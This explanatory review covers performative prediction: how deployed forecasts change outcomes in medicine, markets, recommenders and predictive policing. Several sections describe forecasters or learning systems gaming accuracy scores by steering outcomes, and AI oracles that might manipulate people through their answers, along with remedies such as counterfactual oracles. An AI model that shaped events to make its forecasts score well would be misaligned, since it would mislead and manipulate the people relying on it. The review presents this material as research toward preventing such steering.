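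Researchers often judge a model by its *discrimination*, how well it separates patients who will survive from those who will not. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. In this example the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 after deployment. The model predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do worse, and the policy widened the gap in survival between them and other patients.

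A model can also lower its own AUC by helping patients. If doctors give extra care to patients at high risk of a heart attack, and the care works, those patients become harder to tell apart from the rest. The AUC falls, and a hospital that looks only at the AUC might withdraw a model that was saving lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked through the combinations of three factors: whether the predicted outcome is good or bad, whether the hospital used to treat everyone or no one, and whether the AUC rose or fell. Of the combinations in which the AUC rose, half involved harm and half involved benefit.

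Discrimination is only one kind of accuracy. Another is *calibration*, which means that of the patients given a 40% chance of survival, 40% survive. In the example, the model gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance, but only 20% now survive, so a calibration check would detect a change. But a beneficial change also upsets calibration. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, then doctors either did not change anyone's treatment or changed it only where it made no difference. Perfect calibration after deployment is therefore a sign that the model did not help patients.

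Fewer survivors than forecast suggests harm but doesn't prove it, because the mix of patients or other treatments may have changed in the same months. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly assigns caregivers to work with or without the model and compares their patients' outcomes. Guidance from American and European drug regulators, by contrast, seems to focus mostly on monitoring predictive performance.

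These results come from proofs and simulations, with no patient data. The proofs assume one yes-or-no characteristic, one treatment, and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. In the simulations, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme assumptions about the treatment. How often this happens in hospitals is unknown, but doctors do use forecasts this way. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that seems futile.

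Past treatment can also mislead a model before anyone uses it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) cite a case in which pneumonia patients with asthma looked low-risk in the data because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that relied on the low forecast and gave these patients less care would have removed the reason they had done well.

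### What a reward for accuracy encourages

Unlike the hospital's model, a forecaster who is rewarded for accuracy gains when their forecasts come true, and can earn more by making the outcome easier to predict.

A common way to score a probability forecast is the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the true chance is q and the forecast is r, the expected loss is

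q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)².

When the forecast doesn't influence the outcome, q is fixed and the forecaster can reduce only the second term, which she minimizes by reporting r = q. A scoring rule is *proper* if no report scores better on average than the honest one, and *strictly proper* if every other report scores worse on average.

In the analyst's case, q depends on the report, and substituting q = 0.3 + 0.5r into the formula reduces the expected loss to 0.3 − 0.1r. This loss falls as the report rises, so the best-scoring report is 1, even though the share then has only an 80% chance of rising.

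| Published forecast | True chance | Loss from uncertainty, q(1 − q) | Loss from inaccuracy, (r − q)² | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The honest forecast of 0.6 has no loss from inaccuracy, but it leaves the outcome about as uncertain as it can be. If the analyst announces that a rise is certain, she overstates its chance by 20 points, which adds 0.04 to her loss, but she also makes the outcome more predictable, which reduces her loss by 0.08.

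Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, which means fitting the current data better, from *steering*, which means changing the data so that it is easier to predict. Suppose the analyst has been publishing 0.6 and is considering a switch to 1. On the existing data, where the share rises 60% of the time, a forecast of 1 would have an expected loss of 0.40, much worse than the present 0.24. Publishing it would lower the loss to 0.20, but if she tested it only on the old data, she would reject it.

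In the more worrying case of the newspaper's bank-run forecast, the best report under the Brier score is that a run is certain. A run then happens 94.6% of the time, so the expected loss is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the honest forecast of 10%. A system that searched for the best score would therefore predict a certain run and, in most cases, cause one.

### How far better scoring rules help

These examples go wrong partly because the Brier score penalizes false certainty only mildly. The logarithmic score does better because its penalty is unlimited when an event forecast as certain fails to happen. Under that rule, the analyst's best report is about 82%, and the share then rises about 71% of the time, so the forecast is still 11 percentage points too high.

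Oesterheld and colleagues show that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids the problem. For each such rule, they construct a reaction function with exactly one fixed point, under which some other report scores better than the fixed point. They also show that, under fairly mild conditions, if a smooth reaction function is drawn at random, the probability that the best-scoring report is a fixed point is zero, leaving aside reports of complete certainty.

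The size of the error depends on how much influence the forecast has. For the Brier score with two possible outcomes, the gap between the best-scoring report and the true chance is at most

strength of influence × distance of the report from one half.

For the analyst this gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the actual gap is 0.20. A forecaster with almost no influence therefore has little to gain from misreporting. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes, drawing 1,000 reaction functions at random and completing the calculation for 948. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. The reaction functions were all linear and did not come from real forecasts, so this average does not estimate the size of the problem in practice.

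When there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit, a specially designed rule can bring the best report as close to honesty as anyone likes. However, the stakes must vary enormously. A human expert might stand to gain millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule this accurate requires such uneven stakes, and that no proper rule can be this accurate with three or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation. Chan constructed a simple class of rules for yes-or-no forecasts that does not reward it, in a model that also allows for audits.

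Conditional forecasts do not remove the incentive either. Suppose a company will fund whichever of two projects has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 60% and 10%. An honest forecaster reports both, the company funds the first, and her expected Brier loss is 0.24. If she instead reports 5% for the first project, the company funds the second, and her expected loss falls to 0.09. Nobody checks the false forecast, because the first project never happens. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes this kind of dishonesty and proposes making several forecasters compete under a zero-sum scoring rule to remedy it.

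Boeken and colleagues offer two further remedies. In a decision like this one, the company can tie the analyst's reward to how well the decision turns out, so that she has no reason to steer it towards a predictable failure. It can also penalise only inaccuracy, the (r − q)² term in the table, and ignore uncertainty. A single outcome isn't enough to separate inaccuracy from uncertainty, but if two independent events occur under the same published forecast, with outcomes y₁ and y₂, the product (r − y₁)(r − y₂) equals (r − q)² on average. A penalty of that form would make 0.6 the analyst's best report. This could suit a medical model that gives the same forecast to many similar patients, but it would not work for an election, which happens only once.

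### Learners that shift their own data

All these results assume a forecaster who knows how people will react and picks the report with the best expected score. An ordinary machine-learning program instead treats outcomes as given and makes small corrections to reduce its error on the examples it receives. Oesterheld and colleagues show that updates of this kind lead to fixed points under suitable conditions, so an analyst who repeatedly replaced her forecast with the observed frequency would approach 0.6, not 1. If there were several fixed points, the one she reached would depend on her initial forecast.

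Krueger and colleagues tested what would break this pattern. In their simplest experiment, a program had to predict two random numbers at each step, both with an average of zero, so the right prediction for both was zero. However, if the program predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number would be exactly zero at the next step and so easy to predict. The program could therefore reduce its later error by accepting a larger one now, but it did not do so when trained in the ordinary way.

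The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a program side by side, regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, and varies their settings. With large populations, the programs often learned to make the false prediction, even though the scoring had not changed. A copy that happened to make the false prediction had an easier next task, so it scored well and was copied. Selection therefore rewarded influence on later tasks, which the individual corrections had not done.

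A second experiment used a game in which a program played against its own previous move. Defecting scored half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowered the next round's score by a full point. The researchers set each program to maximize only the current round's score, so it should always have defected. Ordinary training produced defection, but population-based training often produced cooperation. Q-learning, a common method that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, also produced cooperation in three of five runs. The Q-learning program usually repeated its last move, so when it cooperated, it was usually also benefiting from having cooperated in the previous round, and its estimates wrongly credited that benefit to the current move.

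The third experiment simulated a news service. Showing an article increased a user's interest in the topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner and changed users' interests faster and further. By the end, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user. The extra change in interests appeared only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that a program has to predict fairly well before selection can favour influence.

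Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy they call *context swapping*, which moves each program between separate copies of its environment so that another program benefits from any influence it had. This worked in the two simple experiments, except in some runs with small populations, but not in the simulated news service.

These are toy environments, and the researchers built the opportunity for influence into each one. They show that changing the training procedure can produce steering even when the measure of accuracy stays the same, but they don't show how often real systems steer. Similar selection also happens in everyday settings. Suppose a financial website publishes forecasts from ten versions of a model and keeps the one with the best record. A version whose forecasts happen to move prices in the predicted direction will tend to be kept, even though nobody designed it to influence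 the market.

### Scoring only forecasts that nobody has seen

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes scoring a forecast only when nobody could have reacted to it, which removes the reward for influence. The paper deals with oracles, which are hypothetical, very capable AI systems that only answer questions, and with the concern that they might manipulate people through their answers.

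A *counterfactual oracle* is a system that can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. With some small probability, a mechanism hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome, and rewards the system according to a proper scoring rule. Otherwise people read the answer and the system receives no reward, whatever happens next. Since a rewarded answer has had no influence on the outcome, the system's best answer is an honest forecast of what would happen if nobody read it.

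Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the scheme on 26 fictional companies. A hidden forecast had no effect on a company's profit. After a public forecast, the profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A small neural network, trained only on cases with hidden forecasts, eventually predicted profits in those cases almost perfectly, but its public forecasts remained wrong. If a company would have earned 6 without a forecast, the network forecasts 6, and the company then earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 when that forecast is public. A public forecast of 10.5 would be correct, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, but the scheme does not train the network to report this fixed point.

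A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it gives the wrong number to an investor who wants to know what the company will earn. But it may be what people need as a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks an oracle about future risks hopes the predictions will be self-defeating. For example, a health ministry wants to know how many people will fall ill if it does nothing, so that it can prevent those illnesses.

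The scheme has other drawbacks. The system learns only from hidden answers, so if one answer in a hundred is hidden, it learns from about ten of every thousand questions. People must do without the hidden answers, even urgent ones. They also cannot ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be rewarded for forecasting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. An automatic system must be able to measure the outcomes, and the relevant events must still take place when the answer is hidden. For example, an oracle can learn whether a medical treatment works only if doctors sometimes try it without having seen the oracle's forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that hides answers only inside the world model the system uses for planning. People can then read every answer, but the forecasts are only as good as that model.

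### Training on past data and on live outcomes

Training on a fixed set of past cases has a similar effect without hiding anything. A model that learns from last year's share prices cannot change them, so no forecast it makes during training can score better by influencing the outcome. The incentive to influence outcomes appears when developers let people act on the forecasts and then use the results to correct the model or to choose between versions of it. Experiments by Krueger and colleagues suggest that even then, whether a model learns to do this depends heavily on the training method.

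Whether a forecast can affect its outcome matters for language models, which can now learn forecasting directly from results. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), a language model wrote competing lines of reasoning about real questions. The researchers ranked these by how closely the resulting forecasts matched what happened, and trained the model to favour the better ones. The trained model had better Brier scores than both the original model and a version trained on randomised outcomes. If the questions have already closed, this kind of training does not teach the model to influence events. The same method could do so if it were applied to forecasts that people had read and acted on.

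Even so, training on past data might not be enough. *Joint Scoring Rules* describes two ways a model that never influenced anything in training might start to do so in use. It might have learned to search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, and that search would begin to account for the model's own influence once it had some. Or it might have learned a general aim of scoring well, which leads to the same behaviour as honest prediction on past data and differs only after deployment. These are arguments about what could happen, and the 2025 experiment is not evidence for or against them, because it measured accuracy and not influence.

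A test for steering would need to compare the forecasts a model makes when it has reason to think people will act on them with those it makes when it has reason to think nobody will see them. A difference alone would not show steering, because an honest forecaster should also allow for the public's reaction. In the analyst's case, an honest forecaster would report 0.6, and a report well above that would be the warning sign.

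## Retraining on data the model has influenced

After a year of use, all of the trading firm's training data comes from days when it was already trading on its model. Firms usually retrain a model when its predictions drift from outcomes. But if the model caused the drift, the new version will cause more of it, and the firm will have to retrain again. The changes may get smaller each time until the model is nearly stable, or they may get larger.

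*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which the changes from one retraining to the next shrink toward zero, and most later research builds on its framework.

### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues drop the usual assumption that one distribution produces all the data, and give each model its own. Let θ stand for a model's settings, such as the slope and intercept of the firm's line. Then D(θ) is the distribution of signals and outcomes that results when the firm deploys the model with those settings. The model's *performative risk* is

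PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ),

where the loss is a measure of error such as the squared gap between forecast and outcome. The settings appear twice on the right because they determine both the predictions and the data that test them.

A *performatively optimal model* has the lowest performative risk. A *performatively stable model* best fits the data that its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. For the analyst who published a probability that a share would rise, the stable forecast was 0.6 and the optimal forecast was 1.

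Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example of a biased coin, in which the forecast also depends on a signal. To apply it to the trading firm, suppose the firm sorts days into busy ones, with many mentions, and quiet ones. Its model forecasts a rise with probability 0.5 + θ after a busy day and 0.5 − θ after a quiet day. If nobody acted on the forecasts, the share would rise after 65% of busy days and 35% of quiet days. But people trade on them, so the true chance of a rise after a busy day becomes 0.65 + 0.25θ. Quiet days mirror busy ones, so the table shows only busy days.

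| Model | θ | Forecast | True chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before deployment | 0.15 | 65% | 68.75% | 0.216 |
| Stable | 0.20 | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| Optimal | 0.30 | 80% | 72.5% | 0.205 |

The first model matches the old data perfectly, but its forecast is too low as soon as the firm uses it. Retraining raises θ to 0.1875, then to about 0.197, and then towards 0.2, where the forecasts are exactly right. The optimal model overstates the chance of a rise by 7.5 points but still has a lower error, because its more extreme forecasts make the share more predictable. If the firm started with the optimal model, retraining would move it away from it, lowering θ from 0.3 to 0.225 and then towards 0.2.

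The firm can check whether its model is stable using only the data it already collects. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that to check whether the model is optimal, the firm would have to know how every other model would perform on the data that other model would itself produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data never contradict them, even when a better model exists.

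### When retraining converges

In the busy-day example, each round of retraining cut the distance to the stable model to a quarter. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance the data points must move to turn one into the other. If ε is 0.1, changing the model's settings by one unit moves the data by at most 0.1.

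The *smoothness* β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves. Training is a search for the settings at which the average slope is zero, so β also limits how far a shift in the data can move that average away from zero.

*Strong convexity* means that the loss curves upwards, like a bowl, at a rate of at least γ. The same tilt moves the lowest point of a steep bowl much less than that of a shallow one.

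The proof links these quantities. If the settings change by one unit, the data move by at most ε, the slope changes by at most εβ, and the best settings move by at most εβ/γ. When that ratio is below 1, every round shrinks the remaining distance:

distance after k rounds ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ × distance at the start.

With a ratio of 0.5, the distance falls below 1% of its original size after seven rounds. With a ratio of 0.9, it can take 44 rounds. A firm that retrains every three months would wait less than two years in the first case and up to eleven years in the second, and few markets stay the same for eleven years.

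Perdomo and colleagues also show that dropping any one of the three conditions can make retraining fail. For example, suppose the loss is linear in θ and θ must lie between −1 and 1, so the best setting is always at one end of the range. If using a model at one end shifts the data slightly so that the opposite end fits better, retraining jumps between −1 and 1 forever. This happens however weak the model's influence is, because a loss without curvature lets a tiny shift in the data cause the largest possible change in the model.

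If the loss is strongly convex, stable and optimal models differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. The optimal model can still be hard to find, because performative risk may be concave even when retraining is certain to converge.

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation of a bank that predicts loan defaults. They started from real records of 18,357 people, about 45% of whom had defaulted on a loan, and used ten features of each person to make the predictions. After each deployment, the simulated applicants altered three features to look safer: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many property loans they had. Their chance of repaying stayed the same. The features shifted by ε times the model's weights, so a larger ε meant applicants could change them more easily.

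For small values of ε the model settled within a few rounds, and for large values it diverged. Only one of the values tested, 0.01, met the theorem's condition. A version in which the bank made one small correction to its model per round also settled for small ε, although none of the values met the stricter condition for that method. Retraining can therefore settle well outside the range the theorem covers. But the simulated applicants all followed one formula, and real borrowers may react quite differently.

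### Strong feedback and the part a model cannot change

The theorem gives no guarantee when a model's influence is strong, as it may be on a video platform that decides what people see. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies that situation with a simpler model of how people respond.

In Hardt's example, a platform predicts how long visitors will watch a video. Watch time depends partly on the video's quality and partly on the prediction, because the platform gives videos with high predictions a more prominent place. Quality is the *model-independent component*, the part of the target that predictions do not affect. Hardt calls it the "stable signal". In the simplest version,

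average watch time = a × quality + b × current prediction,

where b is the strength of the feedback. The platform retrains by minimising the squared error plus d times the squared prediction. A penalty of this kind, known as *regularisation*, pulls predictions towards zero, and engineers normally use it to stop a model from fitting accidents in its training data. With the penalty, the best new prediction is the average watch time divided by 1 + d, so

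next prediction = (a × quality + b × current prediction) / (1 + d).

The table follows one video of quality 1, with a = 1 and a first prediction of zero.

| Feedback b | Penalty d | Next four predictions | Limit | Actual outcome at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 | none | none |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.67, 1.2, 1.63, 1.97 | 3.33 | 5 |
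| −0.5 | 0 | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| −1.2 | 0 | 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49 | none | none |
| −1.2 | 0.5 | 0.67, 0.13, 0.56, 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.56 |

With b = 0.5 and no penalty, the prediction approaches 2 minutes, and visitors watch the video for 2 minutes. They would watch for only 1 minute if predictions had no effect, so half of the watch time comes from the platform's promotion. Comparing predictions with outcomes would not reveal this, because the two agree.

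With b = 1.2, every extra minute in the prediction adds 1.2 minutes of viewing, so the prediction grows with each retraining but never matches the actual watch time. A regularisation penalty of d = 0.5 stops the growth, and the prediction approaches 3.33 minutes. But visitors then watch for 5 minutes, so the platform underestimates watch time by a third. Further retraining doesn't close this gap, because at the limit the prediction equals the outcome divided by 1 + d.

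A negative b describes self-defeating predictions, such as a forecast of delays that sends drivers to other roads. The numbers in the last three rows could be minutes of delay compared with a normal day, with negative values meaning a faster trip than usual. The predictions alternate between too high and too low. These swings die away when b is −0.5, but widen when b is −1.2 unless a penalty damps them. For either sign of b, retraining converges from any starting point exactly when the absolute value of b is less than 1 + d.

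Hardt's main claim is that the predictions eventually rank the videos correctly even when their absolute values are wrong. Suppose clicks depend 90% on where the platform displays a video and 10% on its quality (a = 0.1 and b = 0.9). A weak video of quality 1 starts with a prediction of 5, and a better one of quality 3 starts with a prediction of 0. Without a penalty, their predictions approach 1 and 3, and the better video moves ahead at the twelfth retraining. Small differences in quality eventually outweigh the starting order because quality contributes again in every round, while the effect of the first prediction fades.

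This result depends on the feedback being equally strong for every video. Hardt also derives the formula for unequal feedback, in which case the order can stay wrong permanently. With a = 1, a video of quality 1 with feedback of 0.9 ends at 10, while a video of quality 3 with feedback of 0.5 ends at only 6. A platform that promotes some kinds of video more heavily than others could therefore keep ranking videos in the wrong order even when its predictions are perfectly accurate.

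Hardt's other remedy is to rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round, so that they cannot grow. If the feedback is positive and equal for all videos, the predictions then come to match the videos' relative quality from almost any starting point. Stronger feedback slows this down but does not prevent it. The method suits a platform that needs to rank videos, but not a bank that needs the actual probability of default.

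For a trading firm, the model-independent component may be close to zero. Suppose mentions have no real relation to returns, but by chance the firm's first fitted line forecasts a return of +0.3% after a day with many mentions. The firm's buying then moves the return by b times the forecast. If the firm retrains each time on only fresh data and b is 0.5, its forecasts fall to 0.15%, then 0.075%, and the false pattern fades. If b is 1.2, they rise to 0.36%, then 0.43%, because the firm's own orders strengthen the false pattern.

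### Estimating the feedback from two retraining steps

The data from one round do not show how much of the watch time comes from the prediction. In Hardt's model, two consecutive retrainings are enough to find out. The contribution of quality is the same in both, so it cancels when the platform subtracts each prediction from the next:

b = (1 + d) × (third prediction − second prediction) / (second prediction − first prediction).

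When b = 1.2 and d = 0.5, the first three predictions are 0, 0.667 and 1.2. The differences between them are 0.667 and 0.533, which have a ratio of 0.8. Multiplying this ratio by 1 + d = 1.5 gives b = 1.2. The platform can then subtract the feedback from the observed watch time to find how much quality contributed. The method also works when predictions grow without limit. With d = 0, for example, the predictions 1, 2.2 and 3.64 differ by 1.2 and 1.44, so b = 1.44 / 1.2 = 1.2.

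Once the platform knows b, it can compute the unregularised stable prediction directly as a × quality / (1 − b). With b = 0.5 this gives 2, as in the table. With b = 1.2 it gives −5, which satisfies the equation, since 1 + 1.2 × (−5) = −5. But watch time cannot be negative, and with this b the formula would also rank the best videos last. A linear response can be a reasonable description over a limited range of predictions, but the stable point for b = 1.2 lies far outside that range.

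The estimate of b fails when the predictions have stopped changing, because both differences are then zero. If a platform's prediction has settled at 2 minutes, the data are the same whether quality contributes 2 minutes and b is 0, quality contributes 1 minute and b is 0.5, or quality contributes 0.2 minutes and b is 0.9. The platform's effect on its viewers differs greatly across these cases.

The formula also fails when something else changes between rounds. Suppose predictions have no effect, but a video becomes more popular and its natural watch time goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 minutes. The predictions are then the same as in the first row of the table, and the formula gives b = 0.5 instead of 0. Hardt notes that when the model-independent component or the feedback varies over time, the ratio can't isolate b without further assumptions.

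Even if nothing else changes, the formula divides one small difference by another as the model settles, so a small error can distort the estimate. Late in the first row, three successive predictions are 1.875, 1.938 and 1.969. If sampling error raised the last one by 0.03, the estimate would be about 0.98, and the platform would think it was close to runaway growth. Hardt's formula pools many videos, which should reduce such errors, but the exact result assumes unlimited data.

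### Stable models that are hard to find

Hardt's model is easy to solve even with strong feedback, because each prediction depends only on its own previous value. In general, though, a model has many settings that affect one another through the data. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether another method could find a stable model where plain retraining fails.

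Once the ratio εβ/γ is slightly above 1, finding a stable model is PPAD-complete. PPAD-complete problems always have a solution, but no one knows an efficient general way to find it. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game from which no player gains by deviating alone. The more exact the answer has to be, the closer to 1 the difficulty begins. For a tolerance of 0.001, hard cases exist with a ratio no higher than about 1.07, even when the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly with the settings.

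Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that any method that relies on queries for the best model on the data another model produces can need exponentially many queries. This result does not depend on an unproven assumption about computation.

These are worst cases that combine many interacting settings with limits on each setting's value, so a particular bank or platform may have a much easier problem. However, Anagnostides and colleagues warn against simply adding regularisation until the ratio falls below 1, because this may eliminate the stable models worth having. Regularisation does less harm in Hardt's simplest case because it scales every prediction by the same factor, which keeps them in the same order.

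### Choosing at random among past models

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid the difficulty by not requiring a single stable model. They keep all the versions produced during training and use one chosen at random each time. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces.

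Their proof uses *regret*, a measure from online learning, the study of methods that update after every new case. Regret is the total loss of the models actually used, minus the total loss of the best single model chosen in hindsight. A no-regret method is one whose average regret per round shrinks to zero. Farina and Perdomo show that a random choice among the models from T rounds is stable to within

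regret after T rounds / T.

This works because no-regret methods keep their guarantee even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the next case. People who react to a model can do no more harm than such an opponent, so the proof holds however they react. Several common procedures are no-regret methods, including retraining on all past data when the loss is strongly convex, and gradient descent, which makes a small correction after each case.

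If a bar's regulars stay at home when the forecast chance of a crowd is one half or more, and go otherwise, no single forecast is stable. Retraining on only the latest night gives forecasts of 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Retraining on the average of all past nights gives 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, and the forecasts settle at or just below one half. In the long run, the bar is full about every second night, and no fixed forecast would have had a lower squared error than one half.

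The example also shows that stability can be a weak guarantee. Someone who knew the regulars' rule could predict every night's attendance perfectly from the forecast, because the bar is empty after a forecast of exactly one half and full after a slightly lower one. The mixture is stable only because it is compared with fixed forecasts.

Farina and Perdomo suggest that their result explains why common training methods prevent runaway feedback loops, but that depends on what counts as runaway. Their bounds for these methods assume that the settings stay within a limited range. Suppose the video platform in Hardt's example has feedback of 1.2 and no penalty, but caps predictions at 10 minutes. Retraining pushes the prediction up to 10 within seven rounds, and only the cap stops it from rising further. Visitors then watch for 13 minutes, but the model is stable by definition because 10 is the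 closest prediction the cap allows.

Choosing a model version at random can also be awkward in practice. Two identical loan applicants could get different decisions because the bank drew different versions for them, and the bank would sometimes use an early version that it had since improved.

### Learning from a sample that reacts

Most of these results concern a whole population, or at least fresh samples from it in every round. In practice, a company often tries a model on a small group first. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation company that tests new route predictions on drivers in San Francisco before releasing them across the Bay Area. The test drivers change their routes in response to the predictions, the company retrains on those routes, and the other drivers then react to the retrained model's predictions.

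Rodemann and colleagues prove upper limits on how much worse the model can do in the population than in the sample. One part of the limit comes from ordinary sampling error and shrinks as the sample grows. Another part depends on the share of people in the sample whose data change after a prediction, and can grow exponentially with the number of retraining rounds. In the worst case, people in the sample behave as predicted while the rest of the population does the opposite. For example, San Francisco drivers might follow the app and make its forecasts come true, while other Bay Area drivers avoid whatever it recommends.

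There is therefore a trade-off between changing people's outcomes and learning from them. An employment agency that sends more job seekers on training courses may help more of them, but its records become less informative about people it has not yet dealt with. Rodemann and colleagues recommend using the model fitted before anyone had reacted, and using the later data to estimate what share of people will react. This gives the tightest guaranteed upper limit on the error, but not necessarily the lowest error, because the limit can rise while the error stays low.

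Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the limits with German employment records. Of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (about 3%) had a change in at least one recorded feature 14 days later. They calculate, with 95% confidence, that the model's error in the population would exceed its training error by at most 0.3 on a logarithmic scale. Sampling accounts for 0.01 of that and the changed records for 0.29. The limit is loose, since always forecasting 50% would give an error of 0.69 on the same scale. They call the exercise a "mere illustration" because a real application would need records of past predictions, which are usually unavailable. Some of the 1,816 records may have changed for reasons unrelated to a forecast.

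### What the theorems assume about people's reactions

In the original framework, the same model must produce the same data whenever someone deploys it. But people who have already reacted to one model often cannot return to where they were. A borrower who closed two credit lines to improve their score under last year's model will not necessarily reopen them when the bank changes its formula. Rodemann and colleagues let the new data depend on the old, and Farina and Perdomo extend their result to reactions that depend on the full history of models. Hardt lets the feedback vary from round to round, so the predictions may never settle on one value, and shows that the first prediction still stops mattering if the feedback remains weak enough relative to the penalty.

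A second common assumption is that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Rodemann and colleagues make this assumption and list about a dozen other papers that do too. The assumption fails wherever an institution acts on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo cite research on public schools in Wisconsin, which give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a certain level. The actual chance of graduating jumps at that level, so a slight change in a student's prediction can change the outcome a lot. Farina and Perdomo's theorem allows such jumps, but the convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues does not.

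The Wisconsin finding comes from real students, but it concerns the form of the reaction, not whether retraining converges. The evidence on convergence comes from proofs and from simulations with invented reactions. To apply the condition ε < γ/β, a bank could calculate γ and β from its loss function and the range of its data. To estimate ε, it would have to deploy different models and record how applicants responded to each.

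## Models that decide or supply their own training data

A borrower who closes a credit line to raise their credit score changes the data by behaving differently, but feedback loops can also form when nobody's behaviour changes. A bank sees repayment outcomes only for applicants its model approves, so the model determines which outcomes enter the bank's records. A language model can also produce training data itself, by generating text that later models are trained on.

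### Patrols and crime records in Oakland

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen so that police can patrol there. PredPol, released in 2011, is reportedly the most widely used program of this kind (The Markup, 2021). Its algorithm, adapted from a model of earthquake aftershocks, gives each area a background rate of crime and temporarily raises the area's forecast after each crime recorded there. Residents report some of these crimes, and officers come across others. Officers can come across crimes only in places they visit, so a forecast that sends them to an area can add to that area's record.

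In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with a national health survey. The survey suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city, but the police records were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the records for each day of 2011. Police who followed its forecasts would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

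That result doesn't involve a loop, because the simulated patrols added nothing to the records. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. The predicted crime rate in the targeted areas then climbed further above the rate elsewhere. The simulation is evidence of what happens if patrols raise recorded crime, but it doesn't measure how much they raise it, because the 20% was assumed.

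### Two districts and an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) explain the loop mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. In their model, one officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn represents the crime records and holds balls of two colours, one colour for each district. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour to the urn.

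Suppose the districts have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball for each. The table shows one possible sequence and omits the days when the officer found nothing, because they leave the urn unchanged.

| Recorded crime | Chance that it is in A | Where the officer finds it | Balls afterwards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | A | 2, 1 |
| Second | 67% | A | 3, 1 |
| Third | 75% | A | 4, 1 |
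| Fourth | 80% | B | 4, 2 |
| Fifth | 67% | A | 5, 2 |

The officer now goes to A 71% of the time, though A has no more crime than B. Imbalances like this are common. The first three recorded crimes all fall in the same district half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if the officer chose by coin toss. The imbalance also does not reliably even out later. From this starting point, every long-run split of patrols is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one district ends up with more than 90%.

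A longer history makes the split less random but preserves any bias it contains. If the urn starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B, perhaps because police used to patrol A more, A's long-run share averages 60% and usually falls between 50% and 70%. Police can't learn from the new records that the two crime rates are equal.

When the crime rates differ, the officer eventually goes only to the district with more crime. Ensign and colleagues give the example of two districts with rates of 10% and 11%. They argue that patrols should be proportional to crime, which would give the second district about 52% of them, but in the long run that district gets them all.

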